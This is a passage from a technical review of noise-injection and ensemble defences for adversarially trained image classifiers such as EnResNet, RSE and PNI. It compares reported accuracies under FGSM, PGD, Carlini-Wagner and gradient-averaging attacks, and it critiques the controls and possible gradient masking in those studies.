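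They attacked the trained networks with FGSM, IFGSM20 and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. They averaged each gradient over five runs (EOT) when attacking noisy networks. Each run of En5ResNet20 includes a noise draw for each of its five members, so the attack used 25 draws per gradient against it and five against En1ResNet20. The gradient of a plain ResNet20 is exact. If poor gradient estimates inflate the figures, they probably inflate those of the single noisy networks most.

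The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages. WideResNet34-10 is a 34-layer residual network with ten times the usual number of channels per layer.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | IFGSM20 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 75.11 | 50.89 | 46.03 | 58.73 |
| En1ResNet20 | 77.21 | 55.35 | 49.06 | 65.69 |
| En2ResNet20 | 80.34 | 57.23 | 50.06 | 66.47 |
| En5ResNet20 | 82.52 | 58.92 | 51.48 | 67.73 |
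| ResNet44 | 78.89 | 54.54 | 48.85 | 61.33 |
| En1ResNet44 | 82.03 | 57.80 | 51.83 | 66.00 |
| En2ResNet44 | 82.91 | 58.29 | 51.86 | 66.89 |
| ResNet110 | 82.19 | 57.61 | 52.02 | 62.92 |
| En2ResNet110 | 82.43 | 59.24 | 53.03 | 68.67 |
| En1WideResNet34-10 | 86.19 | 61.82 | 56.60 | 69.32 |

### From one plain network to five noisy ones

En5ResNet20 beats a plain ResNet20 by 7.41 points of clean accuracy and 5.45 points of robust accuracy under IFGSM20. Adding noise to a single network, without averaging, gives 2.10 of the clean points and 3.03 of the robust points. Averaging five draws from that network adds 0.78 clean and 0.14 robust points. The remaining 4.53 clean and 2.28 robust points appear only when the five copies have separate weights.

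More than half of the robust gain therefore comes from the noise alone, and most of the clean gain comes from the separate weights. These figures do not separate the effect of having several members from the effect of having a larger system overall.

### Two networks without noise

Wang and colleagues tested whether members help without noise by adversarially training two plain ResNet20s together and averaging their outputs. They reported this control in running text rather than in a table, and a reviewer called that section the worst part of the paper because readers had to search back and forth for the numbers. The table below puts the figures side by side, and each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under IFGSM20.

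| | Without noise | With noise | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet20 | 75.11 / 46.03 | 77.21 / 49.06 | +2.10 / +3.03 |
| Two ResNet20s | 75.75 / 47.28 | 80.34 / 50.06 | +4.59 / +2.78 |
| Effect of the second network | +0.64 / +1.25 | +3.13 / +1.00 | |

Adding noise raises robust accuracy by about three points with either one or two networks, and adding a second network raises it by about one point with or without noise, so the two effects are additive. Wang and colleagues conclude that ensembles without noise cannot improve accuracy much. That is true, but under IFGSM20, adding a second noisy network does not improve it much either.

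Clean accuracy, by contrast, rises by 3.13 points with a second network if both networks are noisy, but by only 0.64 if neither is. Extra parameters alone cannot explain the difference, because both pairs have the same number. Averaging over noise cannot explain it either, since averaging two draws from one network raises clean accuracy by only 0.67 points. Noise may lead the two networks to learn different features, or it may improve joint training in some other way. The paper's experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

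A second control is less favourable to noise. Wang and colleagues trained a plain ResNet20 and a plain ResNet44 separately and averaged them. This pair had a robust accuracy of 51.47% under IFGSM20, practically the same as the 51.48% of the noisy ensemble, En5ResNet20. The attack on the pair used exact gradients. The pair's clean accuracy was much lower than the ensemble's, at 77.92% against 82.52%.

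The experiments lack a control that averages five plain ResNet20s, so it is unclear how much of the change in results from two to five noisy members depends on the noise.

### Larger networks and more classes

The gain shrinks as the base network grows. Here are the changes in clean accuracy and in accuracy under IFGSM20 on CIFAR-10:

| Base network | Adding noise | Adding a second noisy member | Both together |
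|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | +2.10 / +3.03 | +3.13 / +1.00 | +5.23 / +4.03 |
| ResNet44 | +3.14 / +2.98 | +0.88 / +0.03 | +4.02 / +3.01 |
| ResNet110 | not reported | not reported | +0.24 / +1.01 |

For ResNet44, noise still adds three percentage points of robust accuracy, but the second member adds only 0.03, or three of the 10,000 test images. For ResNet110, noise and a second member together add barely one point. One plausible reason is that small networks lack the capacity for adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues found, so they have the most to gain from extra members.

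That does not explain why the benefit of noise also seems to fade in ResNet110. Depth may be the cause. Every block adds noise of the same strength, so the total standard deviation of the noise is about 0.30 over the nine blocks of a ResNet20 but 0.73 over the 54 blocks of a ResNet110. Wang and colleagues did not try weaker noise per block in the deeper networks.

Their results from ordinary training, without attacks, fit this explanation. The smaller noisy ensembles classify clean images only slightly better than their base networks. En5ResNet20 reaches 92.74% compared with 92.10% for ResNet20, and En2ResNet44 reaches 93.54% compared with 93.22% for ResNet44. En2ResNet110 does worse than ResNet110, at 93.49% compared with 94.30%, although Wang and colleagues write that noisy ensembles always classify clean images better than the base network and cite ResNet110 as an example. Too much noise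 could explain the drop, but so could a misprint. The large gains in clean accuracy therefore occur only with adversarial training, which lowers the clean accuracy of ResNet20 by 17 points and so leaves much more to recover.

On CIFAR-100, adversarially trained ensembles of ResNet20s gained about as much as on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 46.02% for a plain ResNet20, 50.68% for two noisy members and 51.72% for five. Under IFGSM20, accuracy was 23.23%, 26.25% and 27.80%, respectively. These experiments show the combined gain from noise and additional members, but not how much each contributed, because they include neither a single noisy network nor an ensemble of two plain ones.

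### How much noise, and does it need residual blocks?

If diffusion were what protects the network, the strength of the noise should matter. Wang and colleagues trained En2ResNet20 with four strengths, five times each, and measured accuracy under IFGSM20:

| Noise strength | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 50.05% | 50.06% | 50.51% | 43.51% |
| Spread over five runs | ±0.27 | ±0.35 | ±0.90 | ±3.78 |

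As the noise level rises from 0.05 to 0.4, its variance grows 64-fold, but accuracy changes by less than half a point. Even the weakest noise gives the full advantage over the plain pair's 47.28%. Diffusion should smooth the classifier more as the noise grows, so the flat result suggests that the benefit comes from something else, or that adversarial training adjusts the weights until the extra smoothing no longer matters. Testing levels between 0 and 0.05 would show how little noise is enough.

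*Sparsity Meets Robustness* (Dinh, Bertozzi and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from an overlapping team, tested the role of the residual blocks by removing the direct paths that carry x past each block. Each block then outputs F(x) plus noise instead of x + F(x) plus noise. Such a network no longer resembles Euler's method, and the diffusion argument does not apply to it. When the direct paths were removed, En2ResNet20's lead over a plain ResNet20 fell from 2.77 to 2.70 points under IFGSM20 and from 4.27 to 3.67 points in clean accuracy.

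Removing the direct paths lowered every accuracy, which Dinh and colleagues take as confirmation that the paths are crucial. But the drops were small and nearly all of the gain in robustness remained, so the gain does not seem to depend on the link between residual networks and differential equations.

The same paper gives some evidence that noise changes what the network learns. Dinh and colleagues used a training method that drives unneeded channels, the separate feature maps within a layer, to zero. At the same settings, it removed 8% of the channels in a plain ResNet20 and 41% of those in En2ResNet20. The reduced En2ResNet20 still had an accuracy of 78.28% on clean images and 49.58% under IFGSM20. They also compared one layer of a ResNet20 with the same layer in the first member of an En5ResNet20 and found that the noisy network's weights were more concentrated near zero. This is consistent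 with noise acting as a penalty during training. Joint training may also contribute, because an ensemble can lose channels that duplicate one another.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Unlike FGSM and IFGSM20, the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It chooses a wrong class t and looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖∞ + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ − Z_t, 0 )

where Zᵢ is the raw score of class i for the altered image. The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until class t has the highest score. Wang and colleagues set c = 10 and ran 50 steps of Adam, a common optimisation method, with a learning rate of 0.0006.

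With these settings the attack can barely change the image. It adjusts a variable u for each pixel and sets the pixel value to ½(tanh(u) + 1), which keeps it between 0 and 1. One Adam step typically changes u by no more than the learning rate, so 50 steps change it by at most about 0.03. The pixel value changes by at most half of that, 0.015, or 3.8 levels out of 255, whereas IFGSM20 can change it by up to 8 levels. This is probably why every network in the main table is at least ten points more accurate under Carlini-Wagner than under IFGSM20.

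The Carlini-Wagner attack also makes noise look more effective than it is. Adding noise to ResNet20 raises accuracy by 6.96 points under Carlini-Wagner and by 3.03 under IFGSM20. For ResNet110, adding noise and a second member raises it by 5.75 points under Carlini-Wagner and by 1.01 under IFGSM20. The second term of the Carlini-Wagner formula drops to zero as soon as class t scores as high as the best other class, so the formula doesn't reward changing the image further. As with the FAB attack, the altered image then lies on the border between two classes, where a fresh draw of noise can easily restore the correct answer. An attacker who pushed the image slightly past the border would remove some of this advantage.

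### Attacks made for another network

Wang and colleagues also tested each network on altered images made against a different one. En5ResNet20 correctly classified 62.99% of the images made by IFGSM20 against a plain ResNet20, while ResNet20 correctly classified 58.74% of those made against En5ResNet20. The ensembles were more accurate in every such comparison, including those with ResNet44, ResNet110 and CIFAR-100.

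The ensemble already had much of this lead before the attack. En5ResNet20 is 7.41 points more accurate than ResNet20 on the clean images, but only 4.25 points more accurate on the transferred images. It loses 19.5 points to the transferred attack, while ResNet20 loses 16.4. The pattern is the same for ResNet44, but for ResNet110 the ensemble loses slightly less than the plain network, 19.5 points against 20.4.

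An earlier version of the work, *EnResNet* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018), shows that accuracy under a transferred attack can overstate a network's robustness. Without adversarial training, En2ResNet20 correctly classified 40.19% of the images produced by attacking a ResNet20 with ten gradient steps, but a direct attack with the same budget reduced its accuracy to practically zero.

### Combining networks trained separately

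Joint training requires all members to fit in memory at once, so Wang and colleagues also trained some networks and ensembles separately and averaged their outputs only at test time. The best combination, En2ResNet110 with En1WideResNet34-10, gave the paper's headline figures of 85.62% accuracy on clean data and 57.94% under IFGSM20.

The wide network accounts for most of that robust accuracy, reaching 56.60% by itself. Adding En2ResNet110 raises accuracy under attack by 1.34 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.57 points. The other three combinations pair En5ResNet20 with En2ResNet20, En2ResNet44 or En2ResNet110, and reach 53.15%, 53.86% and 54.87%. Each is 1.67 to 2.00 points above its better component.

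Averaging separately trained networks raises robust accuracy by roughly one and a half to two and a half points, whether or not the networks contain noise. Without noise, two ResNet20s reached 47.86% accuracy under IFGSM20, 1.83 points above a single one, and a ResNet20 and a ResNet44 together scored 2.62 points above the ResNet44 alone.

Wang and colleagues also trained a noisy ResNet20 and a noisy ResNet32 jointly, with learned weights for combining their scores. This mixed pair had an accuracy of 81.56% on clean images and 51.99% under IFGSM20. Two noisy ResNet32s had 81.46% and 52.06%, so replacing one of them with a smaller network barely changed either accuracy. Both pairs were slightly more robust than the larger En2ResNet44, another sign that making a noisy pair larger helps little beyond a certain point.

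### Noise without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, noisy ResNet20s keep at most 0.03% accuracy under IFGSM20, but results for smaller changes show how much the noise does achieve. In the 2018 experiments, the attack took steps of one level each, up to a total of 8 levels:

| Attack steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.02% | 64.43% | 35.97% | 16.21% | 2.60% | 0.47% | 0.06% |
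| En2ResNet20 | 92.63% | 71.32% | 47.78% | 27.19% | 6.33% | 1.09% | 0.25% |
| En5ResNet20 | 92.69% | 69.73% | 44.74% | 24.59% | 5.47% | 0.81% | 0.09% |

En2ResNet20's lead falls from almost 12 points after two steps to less than one point after seven. The attacker needs about half a level to one level more to damage En2ResNet20 as much as ResNet20. Using five members instead of two made the networks slightly less robust throughout.

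The one-step FGSM results are harder to interpret because they changed greatly between versions. With a budget of 8 levels, En2ResNet20 without adversarial training had an accuracy of 12.66% in 2018 and 28.75% in 2019, while the plain ResNet20 stayed near 11%. The 2018 paper does not mention averaging gradients over draws, but adding this step should have strengthened the attack and lowered the accuracy. Whatever caused the difference, the later figure is weak support for the claim that noise alone makes a network more resistant.

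### Do hidden gradients explain the gain?

IFGSM20 succeeds against noisy networks without adversarial training, which shows, as Wang and colleagues argue, that an attacker can obtain useful gradients from them. It does not establish whether an attacker can do the same with the adversarially trained networks, where the gain appears.

Even a poor attack can fool an undefended network. If noise gives the attacker the wrong sign for a quarter of the pixel values, then in a linear unit with weights of equal size, the wrong moves cancel a third of the right ones. The attack has half its full effect, as if the budget were 4 levels instead of 8. Four steps of one level already reduce the accuracy of the undefended En2ResNet20 to 13.92%, and further steps would reduce it more. An adversarially trained network classifies about half of the images correctly even under an exact attack. An attack with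 half the effect would leave many more images correctly classified and make the network look more robust than it is. Popovic and colleagues found this problem in adversarially trained networks with noisy weights.

A better test is to increase the number of draws until the measured accuracy stops falling. Wang and colleagues report results only for five draws. Comparison with the 2018 paper, which used ten attack steps in both training and testing, gives some indirect evidence. With steps of 2/255, En2ResNet20 led ResNet20 by 5.03 points and En5ResNet20 led it by 5.98. In 2019, with twenty steps and gradients averaged over five draws, the leads were 4.03 and 5.45. Other settings may have changed too, but the noisy networks lost more accuracy under the stronger attack than ResNet20 did.

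Other results are evidence against hidden gradients as the main explanation. En5ResNet20 had an accuracy of 51.48% under a direct IFGSM20 attack and 62.99% on adversarial images transferred from ResNet20. If the noise had made the network's gradients useless, the transferred images should have done more damage than the direct attack. Accuracy also stayed level as the noise rose from 0.05 to 0.4, although stronger noise should make gradients harder to estimate.

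The best evidence of this kind comes from Dinh and colleagues, who also tested the networks with NAttack, an attack that uses no gradients from the network. It makes many random changes to an image and uses the network's outputs to shift its search towards the changes that work best. Under NAttack, a plain ResNet20 had an accuracy of 45.88%, En2ResNet20 had 49.35% and En5ResNet20 had 50.21%. Under IFGSM20, the same networks had 47.25%, 50.02% and 51.60%. En5ResNet20's lead over the plain network was almost the same under both attacks, at 4.33 points under NAttack and 4.35 under IFGSM20.

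NAttack beat IFGSM20 on all three networks, including the plain one, by a similar margin. This suggests that IFGSM20 is not the strongest attack available. Attacks without gradients normally do worse than attacks with them, so if NAttack had won only on networks with noise, it would have been a warning sign that the noise was misleading IFGSM20's gradients. The NAttack results do not fully rule this out, because noise in the outputs can also mislead a random search. AutoAttack, published in the same year, later provided a harder test.

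### How firm the figures are

Wang and colleagues told the reviewers that each accuracy is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most about 0.3 points. The three-point gain in robust accuracy from noise is far larger than that, and the one-point gain from a second ResNet20 is probably real. The gains of 0.03 points from a second ResNet44 and 0.14 points from averaging five draws are indistinguishable from zero.

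The figures varied more between papers. When Dinh and colleagues retrained the networks by the same recipe, the plain ResNet20 reached 76.07% clean accuracy and 47.25% under IFGSM20, both about a point better than in 2019. En5ResNet20 reached 81.41% and 51.60%. Its advantage was therefore 5.34 points on clean accuracy and 4.35 under attack, compared with 7.41 and 5.45 the year before. The retrained ResNet20's accuracy under attack is also close to the 47.28% that two jointly trained plain networks reached in 2019, so even the small benefit of a second plain network is uncertain.

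Nearly all the comparisons involve small networks, from about 0.27 million parameters for ResNet20 to 1.7 million for ResNet110. A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper doubted that the method would help models of very high accuracy. The wide network would have been the natural one to test this on, but Wang and colleagues trained it only with noise. They compared it with a published result for TRADES, a different form of adversarial training, rather than with a plain wide network trained the same way. Its 56.60% could therefore be due entirely to its width and training schedule rather than the noise.

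## Experiments with one noisy network averaged over many draws

When Bao Wang and colleagues averaged five draws of a single noisy ResNet20, its robust accuracy rose by only 0.14 points. Other researchers have tested single networks with different kinds of noise, and some averaged many more draws. Every draw uses the same weights, so extra parameters cannot explain any gain from averaging.

### Random self-ensemble

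Liu and colleagues trained RSE on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Their main network was a 16-layer VGG, a plain convolutional network without residual blocks. They added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 to the image and 0.1 before every later convolution, and averaged 50 draws for each prediction. Their attack was the l2 version of Carlini-Wagner, which minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · (lead of the true class in raw score)

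A larger c puts more weight on fooling the network and less on keeping the change small. Liu and colleagues adapted this objective to the noise in RSE. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Defence | c = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |
| Training on one-step attacks | 27.00% | 9.81% | 4.13% | 3.69% | 1.44% |
| Noisy training images, capped activations | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
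| RSE | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |

At c = 0.03, RSE keeps 86% accuracy and the unprotected network keeps 9%. At an average l2 length of 0.21, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against the unprotected network and about 20% of the time against RSE. These changes to the images are very small, however. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.21 changes each pixel value by about one level out of 255, while the usual l-infinity limit is eight levels.

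The limit that a given c places on the size of the change also varies between networks. The attack gains from a successful change only if its squared length is less than c times the original lead. With c = 0.03, the length must be below 0.55 for a lead of 10 and below 0.30 for a lead of 3. A network with smaller raw scores therefore looks more robust at the same c, even if its decision boundaries are no further from the images. Training with noise penalises steep scores, so it may well make the raw scores smaller.

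RSE looks weaker in other comparisons. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) list its accuracy under PGD as 40%, for a different network. The adversarial training in the table is a poor baseline because it used a single step and budgets of 26 to 77 levels. Liu and colleagues also tried multi-step adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels, which did slightly better than RSE but took about ten times as long to train.

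Against weak attacks (c below 0.4), averaging over 50 draws gave about eight points more accuracy than a single draw. On clean images, most of the benefit came from the first ten draws. When c exceeded 1 (an average l2 length above 0.93), the average did worse than a single draw. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because most draws are then wrong, which makes the average wrong too.

They also found that averaging helps less when the noise is weaker. This may be why averaging did so little for EnResNet, which adds no noise to the image itself.

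Adding noise only at test time cut RSE's clean accuracy to about 20%, and much lower levels of noise can also do harm. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a standard deviation of 0.02 was enough to reduce a network's accuracy to chance. Training with noise restored the accuracy and allowed the noise to be raised to 0.07, which improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. The paper nevertheless argues against using ensembles to gain robustness.

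### Training noise and averaging measured separately

In their Neural SDE experiments, Liu, Xiao and colleagues measured clean accuracy with the noise on and off at test time. They used a small continuous version of a residual network, with 115,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, and tried additive, multiplicative and dropout noise. Dropout noise is proportional to the correction the network adds to the hidden state. STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder photograph collections than CIFAR-10.

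| Dataset | Noise | No noise | Noise in training only | Also at test time, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | additive | 81.63% | 83.65% | 83.89% |
| | multiplicative | 81.63% | 83.26% | 83.76% |
| | dropout | 81.63% | 83.60% | 84.55% |
| STL-10 | additive | 58.03% | 61.23% | 62.11% |
| | multiplicative | 58.03% | 60.54% | 62.58% |
| | dropout | 58.03% | 61.26% | 62.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | additive | 45.19% | 45.25% | 45.39% |
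| | multiplicative | 45.19% | 46.94% | 46.65% |
| | dropout | 45.19% | 47.04% | 47.81% |

Training with noise accounts for most of the gain in nearly every row. On CIFAR-10, averaging adds only 0.24 points with additive noise and 0.95 with dropout noise. Liu, Xiao and colleagues tuned the strength of each kind of noise and don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

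On damaged images, by contrast, averaging improved accuracy more than training noise did. Liu, Xiao and colleagues tested dropout noise on CIFAR-10 photographs with blur, fog, pixel noise and other defects, none of which appeared in the training data. Mean accuracy over five levels of damage was 65.4% without noise, 66.2% with noise in training only and 68.6% with averaging at test time as well. On damaged Tiny-ImageNet photographs, training noise lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and averaging then raised it by 0.7. This is likely because damage moves images closer to a decision boundary, where the draws disagree more often and averaging has more errors to correct.

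An attack also moves images towards a boundary, but in a direction chosen to fool as many draws as possible. The evidence on attacks is much weaker. Liu, Xiao and colleagues attacked the networks with multi-step PGD and found that both multiplicative and dropout noise improved accuracy, with dropout noise improving it more. They trained without attacked images, describe no averaging of the gradients over draws, and show the results only as curves. The attack budget is given as l-infinity in the text but l2 in the caption. These curves do not establish that the noisy networks would stay accurate under an attack designed for them.

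### Noise of learned strength

In the standard version of parametric noise injection (PNI), Rakin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each weight. The standard deviation of the noise is α times that of the weights in the same layer, and they learn α for each layer along with the weights.

Ordinary training pushed every α below 0.01, and the network's accuracy under PGD was zero. Adversarial training preserved some of the noise, provided that the training attacks also ran on the noisy network. In a ResNet20, α was between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five convolution layers and no higher than 0.033 in any later layer. When Rakin and colleagues generated the training attacks without noise, accuracy under PGD was only 18.11%.

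They tested their networks on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They describe no averaging of predictions or of the attack's gradients, so this experiment measures the effect of noise alone. The table gives accuracy under attack. The last column is for the same weights, trained with noise but tested without it.

| Adversarially trained network | Parameters | Without noise | With PNI | PNI, noise off at test time |
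|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.27 million | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet32 | 0.46 million | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet44 | 0.66 million | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet56 | 0.85 million | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet20, four times as wide | 4.29 million | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

PNI appears to add between 1.4 and 7.7 points. But when the noise is turned off, four of the five networks are less robust than networks trained without it. As in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the gain depends mostly on noise at test time.

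Rakin and colleagues considered whether PNI's robustness came from the noise spoiling the attacker's gradients, and concluded that this was not the main cause. They pointed out that PNI passed the checklist of five warning signs and outperformed plain adversarial training even under 100 steps of PGD. But extra steps are a poor substitute for averaging gradients over many draws, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient and so moves a pixel value just as far on a misleading draw as on an accurate one.

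Another result in the same paper should have raised doubts. On the wide ResNet20, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average l2 change of 1.97 both with and without PNI. On a larger ResNet18, the average change rose from 2.39 without PNI to 2.63 with it.

Popovic and colleagues tested five versions of PNI on ImageNet at two budgets, using EOT over 25 draws. In all ten cases the noisy network was less robust than the plain one, by 2.7 to 8.3 points. At 2/255, noise in the weights had seemed to raise accuracy from 65.44% to 70.26%, but accuracy fell to 62.70% when the attack averaged gradients. With noise in the layer outputs, which is closer to what EnResNet uses, accuracy fell from an apparent 66.74% to 59.04%. They saw the same reversal in a transformer, although they averaged only five draws there.

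Clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack, rose in all ten cases, by as much as 4.4 points. A possible explanation for both findings is that noise also weakens the attacks used in training. The network would then train on easier images, which would improve its clean accuracy and lower its true robustness. Part of EnResNet's gain in clean accuracy could have the same cause.

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, objected that the noise in PNI keeps shrinking during training, even adversarial training. They add noise after each convolution and learn a separate strength θ for every number in the layer's output. Training alternates between updating the weights with the noise fixed and updating θ with the weights fixed. To stop θ from collapsing, they add a term to the loss,

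−γ · √θ / τ

which rewards stronger noise. The constant γ sets the size of the reward, and τ grows over time so that the reward fades and the network can settle. They also set a minimum value for θ. The noise stays on at test time.

Jeddi and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks with this noise are 4–7% more robust to FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Popovic and colleagues list Learn2Perturb among the defences whose authors relied on the checklist that PNI had passed. Stronger noise also makes single-draw gradients less accurate, so a gain of this size needs to be confirmed with EOT.

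### Random weights and aligned noise

*Adv-BNN* (2018), by two of the researchers behind RSE and their colleagues, made all the weights random. The network learns a probability distribution for each weight and draws a new set of weights on each run. The paper combined this with adversarial training and reported significant improvements over both RSE and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and part of ImageNet. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) re-tested the method with 40 draws per prediction, a number taken from the original paper's results. The original paper's introduction describes random components as a way "to hide gradient information from attackers", which is the kind of protection EOT is designed to undo.

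*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) starts from a theorem about the last layer, a linear classifier with noisy input. The noise gives the classifier's score a variance of wᵀΣw, where w is the weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. According to the theorem, increasing this variance reduces the gap between clean and robust performance. The method therefore adds a training term that aligns the weights with the directions in which the noise is strongest. It also penalises large weights, because training could otherwise increase wᵀΣw just by making the weights larger.

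For example, suppose the true class has an average score of +1, an attacker can lower it to −0.5, and the classifier is right when the noisy score is positive. If the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single draw is right with probability 0.98 before the attack and 0.16 after it. With a standard deviation of 2, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.40. The gap between the probabilities before and after the attack shrinks from 0.82 to 0.29, partly because the classifier has become worse on clean images.

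Averaging removes this benefit. Over many draws, the mean score is +1 before the attack and −0.5 after it, whatever the noise, so the averaged answer goes from right to wrong in both cases. The theorem therefore supports classifying from a single draw but doesn't support averaging. Popovic and colleagues also include Weight-Covariance Alignment among the defences they criticise for relying on the checklist.

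### Noise shaped like the effect of an attack

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Robin Preble and colleagues set the covariance of the noise from measurements instead of learning it. They worked mainly with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and a network with three convolution layers. They ran clean and attacked pictures through the trained network and computed the covariance of the differences between the two in one layer's values. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to that layer and retrained only the later layers, on clean pictures.

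The noise shapes all have the same average variance per coordinate, so that the comparison is fair. "Full" noise has the complete measured covariance, "diagonal" noise keeps the different strengths of the coordinates but makes them independent, and "equal" noise has the same strength in every coordinate. The table shows accuracy under an l-infinity budget of 0.16, or about 41 levels out of 255. AutoPGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

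| Attack | Full | Diagonal | Equal | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

(The text of the paper gives 55% for AutoPGD at a budget of 0.166, which does not fit these results. It gives the same 55% for a budget of 0.10, so the larger budget is probably a misprint.)

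The shape of the noise mattered much less after the first convolution layer than after the second. With noise after the first layer and an attack budget of 0.10, accuracy under AutoPGD was 56% with diagonal noise, 50% with equal noise and 49% with full noise. After the second layer, the figures were 37%, 26% and 54%.

The network did about as well when Preble and colleagues measured the covariance on pictures with random pixel noise instead of attacked pictures. It scored 33% under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.18, compared with 25% for a covariance taken from AutoPGD itself. A possible explanation is that adding noise with this covariance inside the network imitates adding plain noise to the picture. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer with respect to the picture, pixel noise of variance s² changes the layer by noise with a covariance of roughly s²·JJᵀ. Plain noise on the picture was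 about as good against low and moderate budgets, though full noise in the second layer did better against large ones.

Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging over draws in either the predictions or the attacks. Stronger noise improved accuracy against all three gradient attacks at medium and large budgets, but not against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. This suggests that the noise works partly by making the attacker's gradients less useful. Full noise's advantage over diagonal noise was also much smaller under Square Attack. Adversarial training did better even in these lenient tests, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.10, compared with 57% for full noise.

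The results for ordinary damage do not have this problem, because blurring a picture does not require a gradient. With a noise covariance measured on motion blur, accuracy on strongly blurred pictures was 64%, compared with 30% without noise and 29% with either simpler noise shape. The benefit rarely carried over from one kind of damage to another, so the designer has to know in advance which kind to expect.

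### Faults in the processor during training

Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, used noise only during training. They trained networks on a graphics processor running below its normal voltage, which causes occasional arithmetic errors, and then ran the finished networks at normal voltage. The result is a fixed classifier with exact gradients, so the attack needs no EOT and any gain must come from training.

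They lowered the voltage from 1.031 to about 0.81–0.84 volts, the lowest level at which training still finished reliably. To see what errors this caused, they multiplied the same numbers a billion times and compared the results bit by bit. Nearly all the errors were in the bits that hold a number's fine detail, and most were in the less significant ones.

They trained three small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD at a range of budgets. The networks trained at low voltage were more robust in every comparison, though the gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. Power use fell by 34–39%.

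This is a cleaner test than most, but the evidence is still weak. Omidi and colleagues present the robustness results only as curves and call them preliminary. The errors are also tiny. A flip of the lowest bit changes a number by at most one part in eight million, while EnResNet adds noise equal to about a tenth of a block's standard deviation. The two runs in each pair started from the same random seed, but even small differences in arithmetic can lead training to different final weights. Attributing the gap to the voltage would require showing that it exceeds the normal variation between repeated runs, which the curves don't show.

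### Averaging over small shifts

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, tested averaging without changing training. They take a trained network and shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to a limit d in each direction, which gives 49 copies when d = 3. They run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer, shift the resulting features back into place, and average them. The shifts are fixed, so the classifier is deterministic.

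For classification on CIFAR-10, they average just before the last linear layer. A ResNet18 normally averages its features over all positions at that point, so shifting the features back should make little difference except at the edges. The method then amounts to averaging the raw scores of the shifted images. An attacker's perturbation shifts with the image, but it lands differently on the coarser grid in the network's later layers.

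The table shows results for an adversarially trained ResNet18 with a budget of 8/255. In the middle column, the attack targets the network without the shifts. In the last column, it follows the gradient through all the shifted copies.

| | No averaging | Averaged, attack ignores shifts | Averaged, attack includes shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.02% | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| FGSM | 56.21% | 61.02% | 58.81% |
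| PGD, 20 steps | 48.22% | 56.08% | 53.58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 47.38% | 55.53% | 52.73% |
| Worst of these attacks for each image | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not reported |

Under 100 steps of PGD, the gain is 8.80 points if the attack ignores the defence and 6.02 points if it includes the defence. About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from attacking the wrong classifier. The remaining six points are the best evidence in this group of studies that averaging with one set of weights can improve robustness. The gradients are exact, and going from 20 to 100 steps did not reduce the averaged network's accuracy more than the plain network's.

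The AutoAttack result is less reliable because no adaptive version of the attack was reported. The same is true of the paper's most striking result, in which averaging raised an MLP-Mixer's accuracy under PGD from 0.03% to 65.38%. The MLP-Mixer, a network without ordinary convolutions, had no adversarial training. Lao and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are impractical because memory use rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB for one ImageNet-sized image, but that fits easily on the 24 GB graphics card that Omidi and colleagues used.

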